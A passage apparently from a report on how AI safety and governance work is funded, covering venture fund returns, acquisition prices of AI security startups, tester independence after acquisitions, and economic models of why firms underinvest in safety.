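The founders may be rich, but the fund has recovered only 9 per cent of its size. It needs eleven more sales like this one before its limited partners get their money back. To recover the whole fund from this one company, it needs a much higher price:

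$500 million ÷ 15% = $3.3 billion

The fund would need a $10 billion sale to triple its money through one company. It would also have to buy more than 15 per cent of that company at the start, because later funding rounds shrink its stake.

A dozen moderate sales would do as well as one huge one, but they are hard to get. Suppose fees take $100 million over ten years and the partners split the other $400 million equally among 25 steady businesses, each with an even chance of selling for $300 million and otherwise worth nothing. On average the fund would get back about $563 million, a gain of 12 per cent over the decade, which is less than a savings account could earn.

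Or they could choose 25 long shots, each with a 5 per cent chance of a $10 billion sale. A single success brings in $1.5 billion, and the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.95²⁵ = 72%

This second fund has a 28 per cent chance of losing everything, but pension funds and endowments that invest in many funds can tolerate that risk. These odds are invented. Real portfolios are less extreme, but they also tend to earn most of their profit from a few companies.

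To sell for $3.3 billion at ten times yearly revenue, a governance company would need revenue of about $333 million. That is 72 per cent of what Gartner expects organisations to spend on AI governance platforms in 2027, but 7 per cent of its forecast for all products that secure AI. A company that controls agents therefore has far more room to grow than one that sells only risk registers and compliance records.

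### What buyers have paid

Few buyers publish prices, but Palo Alto Networks (2025) reports in its annual filing that Protect AI cost $634.5 million, nearly all of it in cash. Cooley's *CalypsoAI to Be Acquired by F5* (2025), a notice from the startup's lawyers, puts the price of CalypsoAI at $180 million.

The other prices are estimates or press reports. Cisco gave no price when it announced its purchase of Robust Intelligence in *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI*, but *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, from the research firm Forrester, estimates about $500 million. Check Point (2025) gave no price for Lakera, but Calcalist's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* reports an estimate. The Pangea figure comes from TechRadar's *CrowdStrike snaps up Pangea to boost AI security*, and the Entro figure comes from Deutscher's *SailPoint acquires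 AI agent security startup Entro for reported $200M* (2026).

| Company and buyer | Date | Price | Value of a 15% stake | Share of a $500 million fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence, Cisco | 2024 | About $500 million (estimate) | $75 million | 15% |
| Protect AI, Palo Alto Networks | Completed July 2025 | $634.5 million | $95 million | 19% |
| CalypsoAI, F5 | Announced September 2025 | $180 million | $27 million | 5% |
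| Lakera, Check Point | Announced September 2025 | About $300 million (estimate) | $45 million | 9% |
| Pangea, CrowdStrike | Announced September 2025 | About $260 million | $39 million | 8% |
| Promptfoo, OpenAI | Announced March 2026 | Not disclosed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Entro, SailPoint | Reported June 2026 | About $200 million (press report) | $30 million | 6% |

The price OpenAI paid for Promptfoo was probably small by venture standards too. PitchBook data put the company's value at $86 million after a funding round in July 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*. If OpenAI paid three times that, a 15 per cent stake would have brought in about $39 million.

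Forrester's list also includes Aim Security, Prompt Security and Apex Security, which sold for an estimated $105 million to $350 million each. With Palo Alto Networks' own figure for Protect AI, the eight sales on the list total about $2.55 billion. A $500 million fund that owned 15 per cent of each company would have received about $380 million, less than it started with.

That fund could still have invested well. At $16 million per company, the eight stakes would have cost $128 million and returned three times as much. But it is hard to find enough companies like these to invest all $500 million, and no fund could have picked eight winners without also backing some failures.

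Protect AI's last investors had a similar experience. They put in $60 million in August 2024 at a valuation of $400 million, according to SecurityWeek. If that valuation included the new money, they owned 15 per cent and received at most $95 million when the sale closed about a year later. That maximum would be an excellent return for one year, but even if one $500 million fund had invested all $60 million, its profit would have been at most $35 million, or 7 per cent of the fund.

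CalypsoAI's investors waited longer. The company started in 2018 and raised just over $40 million, according to F5, so the sale price was more than four times the money invested. If founders and staff owned 40 per cent, though, the investors got $108 million, about 2.7 times what they put in.

GeekWire reports that Palo Alto Networks agreed to pay $3.35 billion for Chronosphere, which sells general monitoring for software, much more than it paid for Protect AI. A 15 per cent stake in Chronosphere would just repay a $500 million fund. Protect AI was younger and sold into a newer market, so the comparison is weak evidence of what AI security companies will be worth in ten years.

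Some startups sell themselves early because staying independent is hard. Forrester points to tight security budgets and to countries' differing demands for local control, which a small vendor struggles to meet. Acquirers want the startup's specialists and a product they can sell soon, and none wants to be the only large security vendor without a product for AI. The OECD cautions that acquisitions can also be defensive, so an acquisition does not prove that the technology works or sells well.

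Sales of AI security startups have not dried up so far, because big vendors have kept buying after their first purchase. Palo Alto Networks confirmed another AI security purchase in September 2026 (Coker, 2026, *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*). In November, CrowdStrike, also a repeat buyer, moved to acquire Fiddler AI, which monitors AI systems, and Dreadnode, which tests them (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*). New buyers have also appeared. In August, Fortinet bought Virtue AI (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026, *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security*), and Anaconda, which supplies software for building AI, bought Enkrypt AI (*Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026).

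### Small funds and billion-dollar valuations

A $50 million fund, by contrast, would recover all its money if a company in which it held a 15 per cent stake sold for $333 million. The sale of Robust Intelligence or Protect AI alone would have repaid such a fund, and the sale of Lakera would have repaid nine tenths of it.

However, small funds rarely keep 15 per cent, because they cannot afford to buy more shares in each later round. A $50 million fund that ends up with 8 per cent needs a $625 million sale, and only Protect AI sold for that much. Small funds also control little of the money, because a few large firms have been attracting most new commitments.

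Large firms do back small governance companies. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, founders Webster and D'Angelo thank Insight Partners and Andreessen Horowitz, both of which manage many billions of dollars. An early investment costs a firm of that size little and may let it invest much more if the company does well. The returns that funds need don't rule out venture capital for governance tools, but they favour founders who can describe a path to a huge market. A company with a good bias test for loan agents and perhaps 200 likely customers will find that hard.

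Some safety companies have already reached valuations near or above $1 billion. In early 2026, investors valued Braintrust at $800 million, Goodfire at $1.25 billion and LMArena at $1.7 billion, according to New Market Pitch. LMArena's value had nearly tripled in eight months, giving its seed investors large gains on paper. But a 15 per cent stake at the $1.7 billion valuation would be worth $255 million, about half of a $500 million fund. The same stake in Goodfire would be worth $188 million.

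Goodfire may be the first to earn the returns venture funds need. The Information reported that OpenAI had explored buying it for more than $5 billion, a price that would make a 15 per cent stake worth more than $750 million. OneTrust is a precedent in compliance software, since investors still valued it at $4.5 billion in 2023, after its growth had slowed. Neither company has given its investors an exit at those prices, but both are good evidence that safety or compliance work can produce a company large enough for venture funds.

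All three highly valued safety companies also sell something besides safety, such as LMArena's popularity rankings and Goodfire's scientific research. A narrower company might be just as useful for safety and still never be worth a billion dollars. If investors press such a company to broaden its business, some of their money will pay for work that has little to do with safety.

### Do investors ask about safety?

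An investor can also influence safety by asking about it before funding any AI company, whether or not the company sells governance tools. For example, a fund considering a startup that makes AI loan agents could ask for the results of its bias tests. Nobody knows how often investors do this. The OECD's proposed study of investors' criteria would also examine whether standard terms for trustworthy AI could help investors judge companies consistently.

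In November 2023, more than thirty venture firms publicly signed voluntary commitments on responsible AI drawn up by Responsible Innovation Labs, an American non-profit. The firms agreed to encourage the startups they back to forecast risks and test their products. There is no penalty for breaking the commitments, and signing them does not show that a firm has ever turned down a profitable company.

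In *Risky Business*, Amnesty International (2021) surveyed the world's fifty largest venture firms about their human rights checks and found only one whose process might meet the United Nations' standard. The survey came before the boom in generative AI and did not cover AI safety specifically, so it is weak evidence about what investors do today. But it suggests that many large firms had little practice in looking for harm to people outside the deal.

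A few funds specialise in safety. One of them, Juniper Ventures, joined Goodfire's $150 million round, according to New Market Pitch. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup programme Y Combinator, launched the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund in 2025 to back very young companies. These funds can usually accept a modest exit because they are small, and their partners may recognise a useful product that a general investor would miss.

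Their small size also limits what they can do. A $50 million fund that has $40 million left after fees and invests it over four years spends $10 million a year. That is about 2 per cent of the $479 million in funding that New Market Pitch counted for governance companies in eleven months. The fund could pay for several prototypes, but the companies would soon need money from investors who want larger exits.

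Corporate investors may also accept a small exit because they want to use the product. Norm Ai turns regulations into software agents that check compliance. Its backers include Vanguard, Blackstone, and the investment arms of Citi and New York Life, all of which have many rules to follow. If the tool saves Citi money every year, the bank can benefit overall even if its shares in Norm Ai earn only a modest return. Such investors will mostly favour tools that solve their own problems, so they are unlikely to fund much protection for other people.

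### What a sale changes

A sale can bring a tool to far more customers. Check Point protects more than 100,000 organisations and is building Lakera's software into its own products. A bank that already uses Check Point could then add prompt injection tests without vetting an unfamiliar startup. Forrester expects this to save customers from having to combine separate tools, but warns that integration takes time and advises customers to ask whether the new features will cost extra.

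More than 350,000 developers had already used Promptfoo's tests, and the company had only 23 staff. OpenAI (2026) said it would build the tests into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, so that customers could find weaknesses while developing an agent. Webster and D'Angelo also expected access to OpenAI's research on the models, which could let them fix some model problems that an outside tester could only report.

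This access comes with a loss of independence. Suppose the bank uses Promptfoo to decide whether its loan agent should run on an OpenAI model or a competitor's. Before the sale, none of Promptfoo's owners had a model in the comparison. Now OpenAI employs the people who write the tests, and it gains if its own model does well. Even without falsifying a result, the team could favor OpenAI by spending more time on attacks that OpenAI's models already resist, or by being slower to support a competitor's new model.

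Promptfoo's founders promised to keep its main testing software open source and to keep supporting models from many developers. Keeping the software open is a real safeguard because anyone can read the tests, run them on an OpenAI model and publish the result. If OpenAI neglected the project, other programmers could continue it from a copy, but they would need time and money, and they could not copy the parts of the business that were never open.

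A security vendor has less to gain from overrating a model, since it usually does not sell one, but it does sell protection. After buying Dreadnode, CrowdStrike will own a company that tests AI systems while also selling software meant to keep those systems safe, so a customer who wants to know whether that software works should probably hire a different tester. Lakera already sold both tests and protection before Check Point bought it, so a startup can have this conflict without being acquired.

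Independence matters less for some products. *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic bought Opaque Systems, whose technology uses hardware to protect sensitive data while an AI system works on it. Customers need that protection to work, but they do not rely on Opaque to evaluate Anthropic's models.

Goodfire is closer to the opposite extreme, because it is one of OpenAI's outside assessors. If OpenAI had bought the company, its researchers might have had better access and more computing power, but they would have been assessing their own employer. Other developers might also have stopped letting Goodfire examine their models.

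Ownership can also change before a sale. Cisco had invested in Robust Intelligence before agreeing to buy it, according to SecurityWeek's *Cisco to Acquire AI Security Firm Robust Intelligence*. Anthropic holds shares in Goodfire. A small stake gives an investor much less control than buying the company would, but customers who rely on a tester's assessments still have reason to ask who owns the tester.

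Companies that take venture funding find it hard to promise lasting independence, because a fund eventually has to turn its shares into cash, usually by selling them to another company or investor. Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's outside assessors, said in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. That gives its directors grounds to refuse a buyer who would compromise its work, but does not forbid them to sell.

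## Why might markets spend too little on safety?

A company pays the full cost of making its AI safer but often bears only part of the harm if it doesn't, so it has reason to spend too little. This can get worse because buyers can't easily tell good safety work from bad, and because developers that stop to test may fall behind competitors. Most of these arguments imply too little safety work of every kind, including inside AI companies. The argument about buyers judging quality applies most directly to governance tools.

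### Harm to other people

Suppose a company spends x million dollars on safety, and the expected harm from its AI (the average over good and bad outcomes) is:

expected harm = 100 / (1 + x) million dollars

With no safety spending, the expected harm is $100 million. The first million dollars of spending reduces it to $50 million, and the second only to $33 million. Society bears both the harm and the cost of preventing it, so the best level of spending for society minimizes their sum. That level is $9 million (x = 9), where the last dollar spent prevents one dollar of harm.

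A company that bears 4 per cent of the harm has a total cost of x + 4 / (1 + x), which is lowest when it spends $1 million (x = 1). The expected harm is then $50 million instead of $10 million.

| Share of harm the company bears | What it spends | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 million | $10 million | $19 million |
| 25% | $4 million | $20 million | $24 million |
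| 4% | $1 million | $50 million | $51 million |
| 1% | Nothing | $100 million | $100 million |

If the company in the third row spent another $8 million, it would prevent $40 million of harm but save itself only $1.6 million. Economists call the other $38.4 million an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is not reflected in its price.

These numbers are invented, and the real share varies with the type of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) argues that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For example, a person who appears in a fake intimate image suffers psychological and social harm that the maker of the image software does not.

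Investors usually leave externalities out too. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe how an investor might value an AI project:

value = expected return − λ × σ

Here σ is how widely the return could vary and λ is how much the investor dislikes that uncertainty. If two startups each have an expected return of $50 million, a σ of $20 million and a λ of 0.5, both are worth $40 million to the investor, even if one of them will probably do $30 million of damage to strangers. In a boom, λ might fall to 0.1, which would raise both values to $48 million without making either product safer.

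Externalities reduce funding for some governance tools much more than for others. A bank, for example, has more reason to pay for agent security than for tests that protect loan applicants. Moreira Tomei and colleagues point out that uncertainty about AI risk is a major reason businesses hesitate to adopt AI, so sellers can profit by reducing that uncertainty. But this incentive only helps with risks customers worry about.

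### Who pays for safety when one company supplies many?

Most businesses rent a model from a developer and then adapt it, so both can spend money on making it safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out how much each would spend if it cared only about profit. Its example is a group of competing travel agencies that rent a model for their customer service chatbots. If a chatbot gave a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency would lose business or pay a penalty. In the basic version of the analysis, the developer bears none of these losses directly.

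The companies make their decisions in four stages:

1. The developer decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. Each agency negotiates a fee with the developer.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add itself.
4. The agencies compete for customers and decide how much to sell.

Each company looks ahead, so the developer chooses its spending with the later fee negotiations in mind.

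Safety training lowers an agency's cost for each sale:

cost = a + b / n^β

Here, n is the number of useful training examples, and a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, including the cost of any accidents that training can't prevent. A barely trained model adds b in accident costs, and β measures how quickly training reduces that extra cost. If a is 50 cents, b is 20 cents and β is 0.5, the cost is 70 cents with one example, 52 cents with 100 and 50.2 cents with 10,000. The early examples save far more than the later ones.

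The developer's examples are less relevant to any one agency than the agency's own, so Tsoy raises their number to a power ρ between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 examples from the developer are worth 100 of an agency's own. But the developer's examples help every agency, so they can still be the cheaper way to make all the chatbots safer.

The developer may still spend too little on safety because it and each agency split the gain from their deal according to their bargaining power. Suppose better safety training is worth $100,000 to an agency and the two sides have equal power. With a subscription fee, the developer pays for all the training but can charge only $50,000 more, so it stops training too early. If ρ is 0.5 and the agencies also do some training, the developer uses only a quarter as many examples as would be best for the industry.

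In Tsoy's model, the developer's underspending makes chatbots less safe only when the developer already does so much safety training that the agencies add none. Otherwise, each agency has a target for total safety and adds whatever training the developer left out. Customers then get an equally safe chatbot, but every agency pays separately for work the developer could have done once. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay the developer more, but each negotiates alone.

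Competition has the opposite effect on the agencies. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so part of what it gains is lost by them. For five agencies with moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β at 0.5, the formulas imply that each agency's safety target is about 76 per cent higher than the level that would maximise the industry's profit.

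That is not necessarily too much for everyone else. In the same example, the target is about 4.5 per cent below the level that is best for companies and customers together, and even that level does not account for any direct harm that customers suffer from accidents.

Tsoy then considers minimum safety standards that governments could set. A standard for the agencies' chatbots has no effect if the agencies already meet it. A stricter one raises safety, but it also raises costs and might lead agencies to give up on AI. A standard for the developer's model makes the developer spend more without reducing total safety, and a moderate one saves the agencies from duplicating each other's work. If it is too strict, the developer may leave the market.

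Larger fines for accidents increase safety spending but reduce profits, which could slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies increase both safety and profits, at public expense. To raise total safety, the subsidy has to go to the agencies if they do some of the training, and to the developer if the agencies do none.

Changing liability law doesn't always increase safety spending. If the law shifts some of the agencies' existing liability to the developer, the developer charges higher fees and nobody's safety spending changes. New liability increases safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it makes AI less profitable for everyone, and safety spending may fall.

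All of these results assume perfect enforcement and cover only everyday errors, such as offensive replies and unqualified advice, not catastrophes. An agency can work out what a few bad answers will cost it, and more training data should reduce their number fairly predictably, but neither is true of a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

Tsoy's model suggests that developers do too little safety work on everyday errors. It does not show that governance tools get too little money, because safety spending in the model pays for training data, not for monitoring software or outside tests. If developers leave gaps, their customers have to fill them, and some may buy governance tools to do so, but this inference goes beyond the model.

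### Quality that buyers can't see

A bank that hires a tester for its loan agent can't easily judge the tester's work, even afterwards. Suppose the agent has a 2 per cent chance of a serious failure each year after a careless test and a 1 per cent chance after a careful one. Failure is unlikely either way, so if the bank starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that its tester was careful, a year without a failure should raise that only to 50.3 per cent.

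Economists call a product a credence good when buyers can't judge its quality even after buying it. Car repairs are an example, because most drivers can't tell whether the old part needed replacing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the abilities of AI models. Customers can't assess these directly, so they rely on scores from benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. But a benchmark or an audit can be a credence good too.

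Careful testing of AI systems costs more, but buyers may not be able to tell it from careless testing. If a careful tester charges $200,000, a careless one charges $50,000 and their reports look alike, a bank has little reason to pay the difference. Careful testers then have to test less thoroughly or lose customers. Investors have the same difficulty, because a startup's sales figures don't show whether its tests find serious faults.

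The usual way of paying for tests adds to the problem, because a tester chosen and paid by the company under test may lose next year's contract if it reports many faults. Like a tester that a developer owns, it can favour the client without falsifying anything, for instance by agreeing to a narrow set of tests. Dave and colleagues note that evaluators also face a conflict of interest when they sell other services to the developers they evaluate. In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum proposed minimum conditions for independent evaluation, covering access to the model, payment that depends on the outcome, and when an evaluator should withdraw.

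Fees for each test can also favour rich developers, who can afford more submissions. Suppose a developer submits ten equally good versions of a model, and chance typically moves each score up or down by 2 points. If the developer publishes only the best score, that score will be about 3 points too high on average. Dave and colleagues suggest that funders might mistake such scores for signs of a better model and give the developer more money, which it could spend on more submissions. They have tested this only in a small set of simulations.

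Some testers do have good reasons to be strict. A tester with many clients could lose them all if it approved a product that failed publicly. Insurers that inspect agents also have their own money at stake. Moreira Tomei and colleagues report that higher premiums led commercial property owners to install new roofs and make other improvements. But insurers of buildings have long records of storms and fires. If serious AI failures are rare, a careless insurer could charge low premiums and look successful for years.

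If this argument is right, careful independent testing gets too little funding, but total funding for governance tools is not necessarily too low. Customers may already spend too much on certificates that give them little information, and investing more in the companies that issue those certificates would not make anyone safer.

### When funders follow scores

According to Dave and colleagues, funders from venture firms to foundations choose AI developers by their benchmark scores, popularity with customers, media coverage and record of incidents. Funding then goes to developers with high scores, which gives every developer more reason to pursue high scores. If safety counts for little in the benchmarks, developers will give it little weight too.

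To explore these effects, they built a simulation that runs for 40 monthly rounds, with six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Language models make decisions for the developers, regulator and funders, while fixed rules govern the customers and the media outlet. Each developer divides its budget between research, safety and its product. The scores, averaged over 13 benchmarks, give more weight to reasoning and coding than customers do and, late in a run, less weight to safety.

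The main experiment tested keeping questions and scoring weights private, a common remedy when developers train their models to pass particular tests. Making benchmarks fully private instead of fully public narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on ten of the 13. It widened the gap on the other three in all ten runs that used language models.

One of the three was a clinical reasoning benchmark meant mainly to test knowledge. The private version gave more credit for general reasoning, where the developers were already strong. Scores went up, but the models had not become more useful to clinicians.

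The simulation can only suggest hypotheses. Dave and colleagues chose the customers' needs and the benchmarks' weights, and they built funders' interest in scores into the design, so the results can't show that real investors behave this way. One example run also contained a strong incentive for safety, because a critical incident reduced the leading developer's market share by 36 percentage points in a single round. The simulation isn't enough evidence to expect real customers to react that strongly.

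If real funders reward scores, developers will probably spend too little on safety compared with reasoning and coding. Governance tool companies might still do well, because someone has to run the benchmarks. The danger for them is that investors back the most popular measurements rather than those most relevant to safety. LMArena's $1.7 billion valuation for its popularity rankings fits this pattern.

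### Races between developers

*Racing to the precipice*, an early model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. In the model, each team may neglect safety to finish first. Having more teams, more hostility between them, or information about rivals' progress can make a disaster more likely.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) illustrates this with a game in which two developers each decide whether to work safely or unsafely throughout the race. Unsafe work is faster but carries a chance p of losing everything. The table shows what a developer can expect to earn.

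| The developer's choice | If its rival works safely | If its rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − p) | 68 × (1 − p) |

If p is 30 per cent, a developer that works unsafely earns 85 against a safe rival and 48 against an unsafe one. Working unsafely is the better choice in both cases, so both developers do it and earn 48 each, although they would have earned 59 each if both had worked safely. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses the term for competition between AI labs in an article by Gilson (2026).

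The result changes when unsafe work is risky enough for the developer itself. Once p reaches about 52 per cent, a developer with a safe rival does better by working safely too. Between 52 and 92 per cent, developers have no reason to change if both are working safely or both are working unsafely. Above 92 per cent, safe work is always better. In this game, developers therefore reliably choose safety only when they face very large losses of their own.

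*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) applies the idea to spending. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In the paper's model, each company divides limited resources between reaching AGI sooner and making it safer. When more companies compete, each puts a larger share into speed.

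If enough companies are competing to build AGI, they keep racing even when they expect it to do them more harm than good. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

In the same model, giving each competitor more money can reduce the risk when there are only a few, because they spend enough of it on safety, but it increases the risk when there are many. The record sums that investors gave OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 could therefore have either effect.

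### How much does racing change?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares developers that race with developers that follow a common speed limit. In his model, safety knowledge grows over time, so a month's delay can make a catastrophe less likely. A developer accepts the delay only if it reduces the danger by more than a certain amount:

required reduction = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

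N is the number of developers, and r is the cost of waiting a month for future profits. The value of κ shows how much a month's lead improves a developer's odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. Gan uses three developers, an r of 0.25 per cent, a κ of 0.075 and a π of one half:

3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

The first part is three times the loss from waiting because each developer counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. The second part comes from the fear of losing the market. If all the developers followed a common rule, none would gain or lose a lead, so together they would accept any month of delay that reduced the danger by more than 0.25 per cent. Danger here means cumulative hazard, which is nearly equal to probability when the risk is small.

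In Gan's main scenario, three racing developers take 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses the best human scientists, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 per cent.

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose κ so that racing developers would put half their computing power into research. The model also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses the best scientists. When Gan lowers the 75 per cent to 25 per cent, competition for the market explains about 44 per cent of the difference between racing and a common rule, down from 65 per cent.

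Gan's results also suggest that more safety spending may not be enough. In the main scenario, developers use 5 per cent of their computing power for safety. Raising every developer's share to 25 per cent reduces the chance of catastrophe only to 54 per cent, partly because developers respond by doing research faster. For the same reason, he expects little slowing from the safety audits that six companies accepted in a White House accord in September 2026.

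Racing models therefore mainly support the claim that developers do too little safety work and leave too little time for it. They do not show that investors put too little into governance tools. A developer in a hurry may pay for a test that takes a day instead of a week, but it has much less reason to pay for one that would delay a release by three months. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers who do extra testing can lose market share to less cautious competitors.

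### When reputation and liability help

Developers may slow down without being required to if a disaster would ruin them too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can see and respond to each other's progress. If AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may end both companies' profits. The companies race when this risk is low and keep pace with safety research when it is high. In between, either outcome is possible.

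Suppose both companies' profits grow by 10 per cent a year if they race and by 6 per cent if they keep pace with safety research. The slower path is then better for both only if racing carries a risk of disaster of at least 4 per cent a year. A risk of 2 per cent could be terrible for the public without making the companies slow down, because in this model they count only their own profits.

Damage to a company's reputation can work in the same way. All AI companies have reason to be careful if one company's disaster would drive customers away from all of them, but a company has less to fear from a rival's disaster if the rival's customers would switch to it. In Tsoy's model, customers switch between travel agencies in this way, and each agency invests in safety because it would lose business after its own accidents.

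The models differ on whether one cautious company can get its rivals to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a believable promise to go slower can lead rivals to do the same. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, and may even speed up if the prize for winning is small compared with what they already have.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer a company can hide its progress, the more it gains by abandoning restraint. An independent tester who could verify what each developer has built would make it easier for them all to hold back. Racing does imply too little funding for this governance tool, because every developer would benefit from the checks but prefer that others pay for them.

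Legal liability can make a company bear more of the harm it causes, but more liability is not always better. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when companies release AI that may turn out to be unsafe. A company without competitors chooses the right time if:

harm it doesn't pay for / harm it pays for = customers' benefit / company's profit

For example, if customers gain $3 for every $1 of profit, the company receives a quarter of the benefit, so it should pay for a quarter of the harm. With less liability it has too much reason to release early, and with more it has too much reason to wait. This rule is about when to release, so it doesn't contradict the first example in this section, where a company spends the right amount on safety only if it bears all the harm.

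When two companies compete, even well-designed liability may not be enough. The first to release its product gains a larger share of the market, so both may release too early. This is more likely when they use similar technology, because if one product is safe, the other is more likely to be safe too, which makes an early lead more valuable. When testing before release is unreliable, a useful product may instead arrive too late, because each company waits for the other to find out whether the technology is safe.

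In practice, liability depends on whether victims can prove who caused the harm. If agents from several companies interact and cause a loss, it may be impossible to show which developer was responsible. Ability to pay is less of a problem for ordinary damages. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major AI developers would be too poor to pay them. But no developer could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

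Liability should increase demand for governance tools mainly where a court can trace the harm. A bank that might have to defend its loan decisions, for example, has good reason to buy logging and bias tests. When harms are very large or hard to trace, liability still leaves other people bearing much of the loss, so AI developers and their customers will tend to spend too little on safety.

### How much would be enough?

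Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tries to estimate how much should be spent to reduce the risk of human extinction. He starts from the value US government agencies place on saving one life, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000).

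The best level of spending also depends on how much it helps. Jones gives a rough formula, where s is the share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1 per cent. If effectiveness is 0.01, the risk is 1 per cent and remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, the result is 1.8 per cent of GDP.

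In the full model, the best spending is much higher, at 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. The model assumes a single 1 per cent risk of extinction at the end of the ten years, half of which no amount of spending can remove. It also assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Jones gives no value to future generations in the baseline, so the figure does not depend on any duty to them. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

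| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of assumptions, including risks between zero and 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations, and zero in 33 per cent, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

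However, the baseline does not fit the paper's figures. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. In the model, this reduces the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, about a quarter of its cost.

The model appears to count ten years of spending as one. It measures the value of life in years of consumption but doesn't multiply the consumption people give up by the number of years they give it up. If this is corrected and the other baseline assumptions are kept, optimal spending falls to zero. The original 15.8 per cent is then optimal at a risk of 10 per cent, and spending 1 per cent of GDP makes sense once the risk is about 2.6 per cent. The simulations use the same model, so their average is probably much too high as well.

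Jones's broader conclusion may still hold for people who think the risk is larger than his baseline. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. With a 5 per cent risk, the corrected model gives 8.3 per cent of GDP. Counting one future generation as the table does brings the corrected figure to about 5 per cent of GDP even with a 1 per cent risk.

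The least certain assumption may be how much the money would achieve. No one has spent a year's GDP on AI safety, so there is no evidence that doing so would remove half of the removable risk. The first few billion dollars might do far more than the model implies if good projects lack money, or far less if there are too few researchers to carry them out.

One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson. New Market Pitch counted $626 million for safety companies worldwide in 2025, about 0.2 per cent of that amount. The comparison is a poor guide to how much investors should put into governance tools, because Jones's total would include developers' own safety work and public research. In his model, a dollar reduces the risk by the same amount whoever spends it.

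## Who pays for AI safety work besides venture investors?

AI developers, philanthropists and governments together probably spend more on AI safety work than venture investors do. Safety companies raised $626 million in 2025. The main philanthropic funder committed $351 million that year, so non-venture funding would be higher if developers spent more than $275 million, or 0.4 per cent of what seven frontier developers raised in their largest rounds of 2025. But much of the non-venture money has only been promised, and a growing part of it depends on the value of AI companies' shares.

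### Developers

AI developers may be the largest funders of safety work, but their spending is the hardest to measure. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the company as investing "heavily" in safety and in alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs part of its foundation, writes that AI companies put "substantial resources" into the safety of their models, but he gives no amount. A company that listed on the stock market would not necessarily disclose more, because accounting rules let it report all its research and development as one figure. Outsiders mostly have to rely on companies' promises and on what former staff tell reporters.

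OpenAI made the best-known promise in July 2023, when it said it would devote, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI far more capable than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune magazine then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent.

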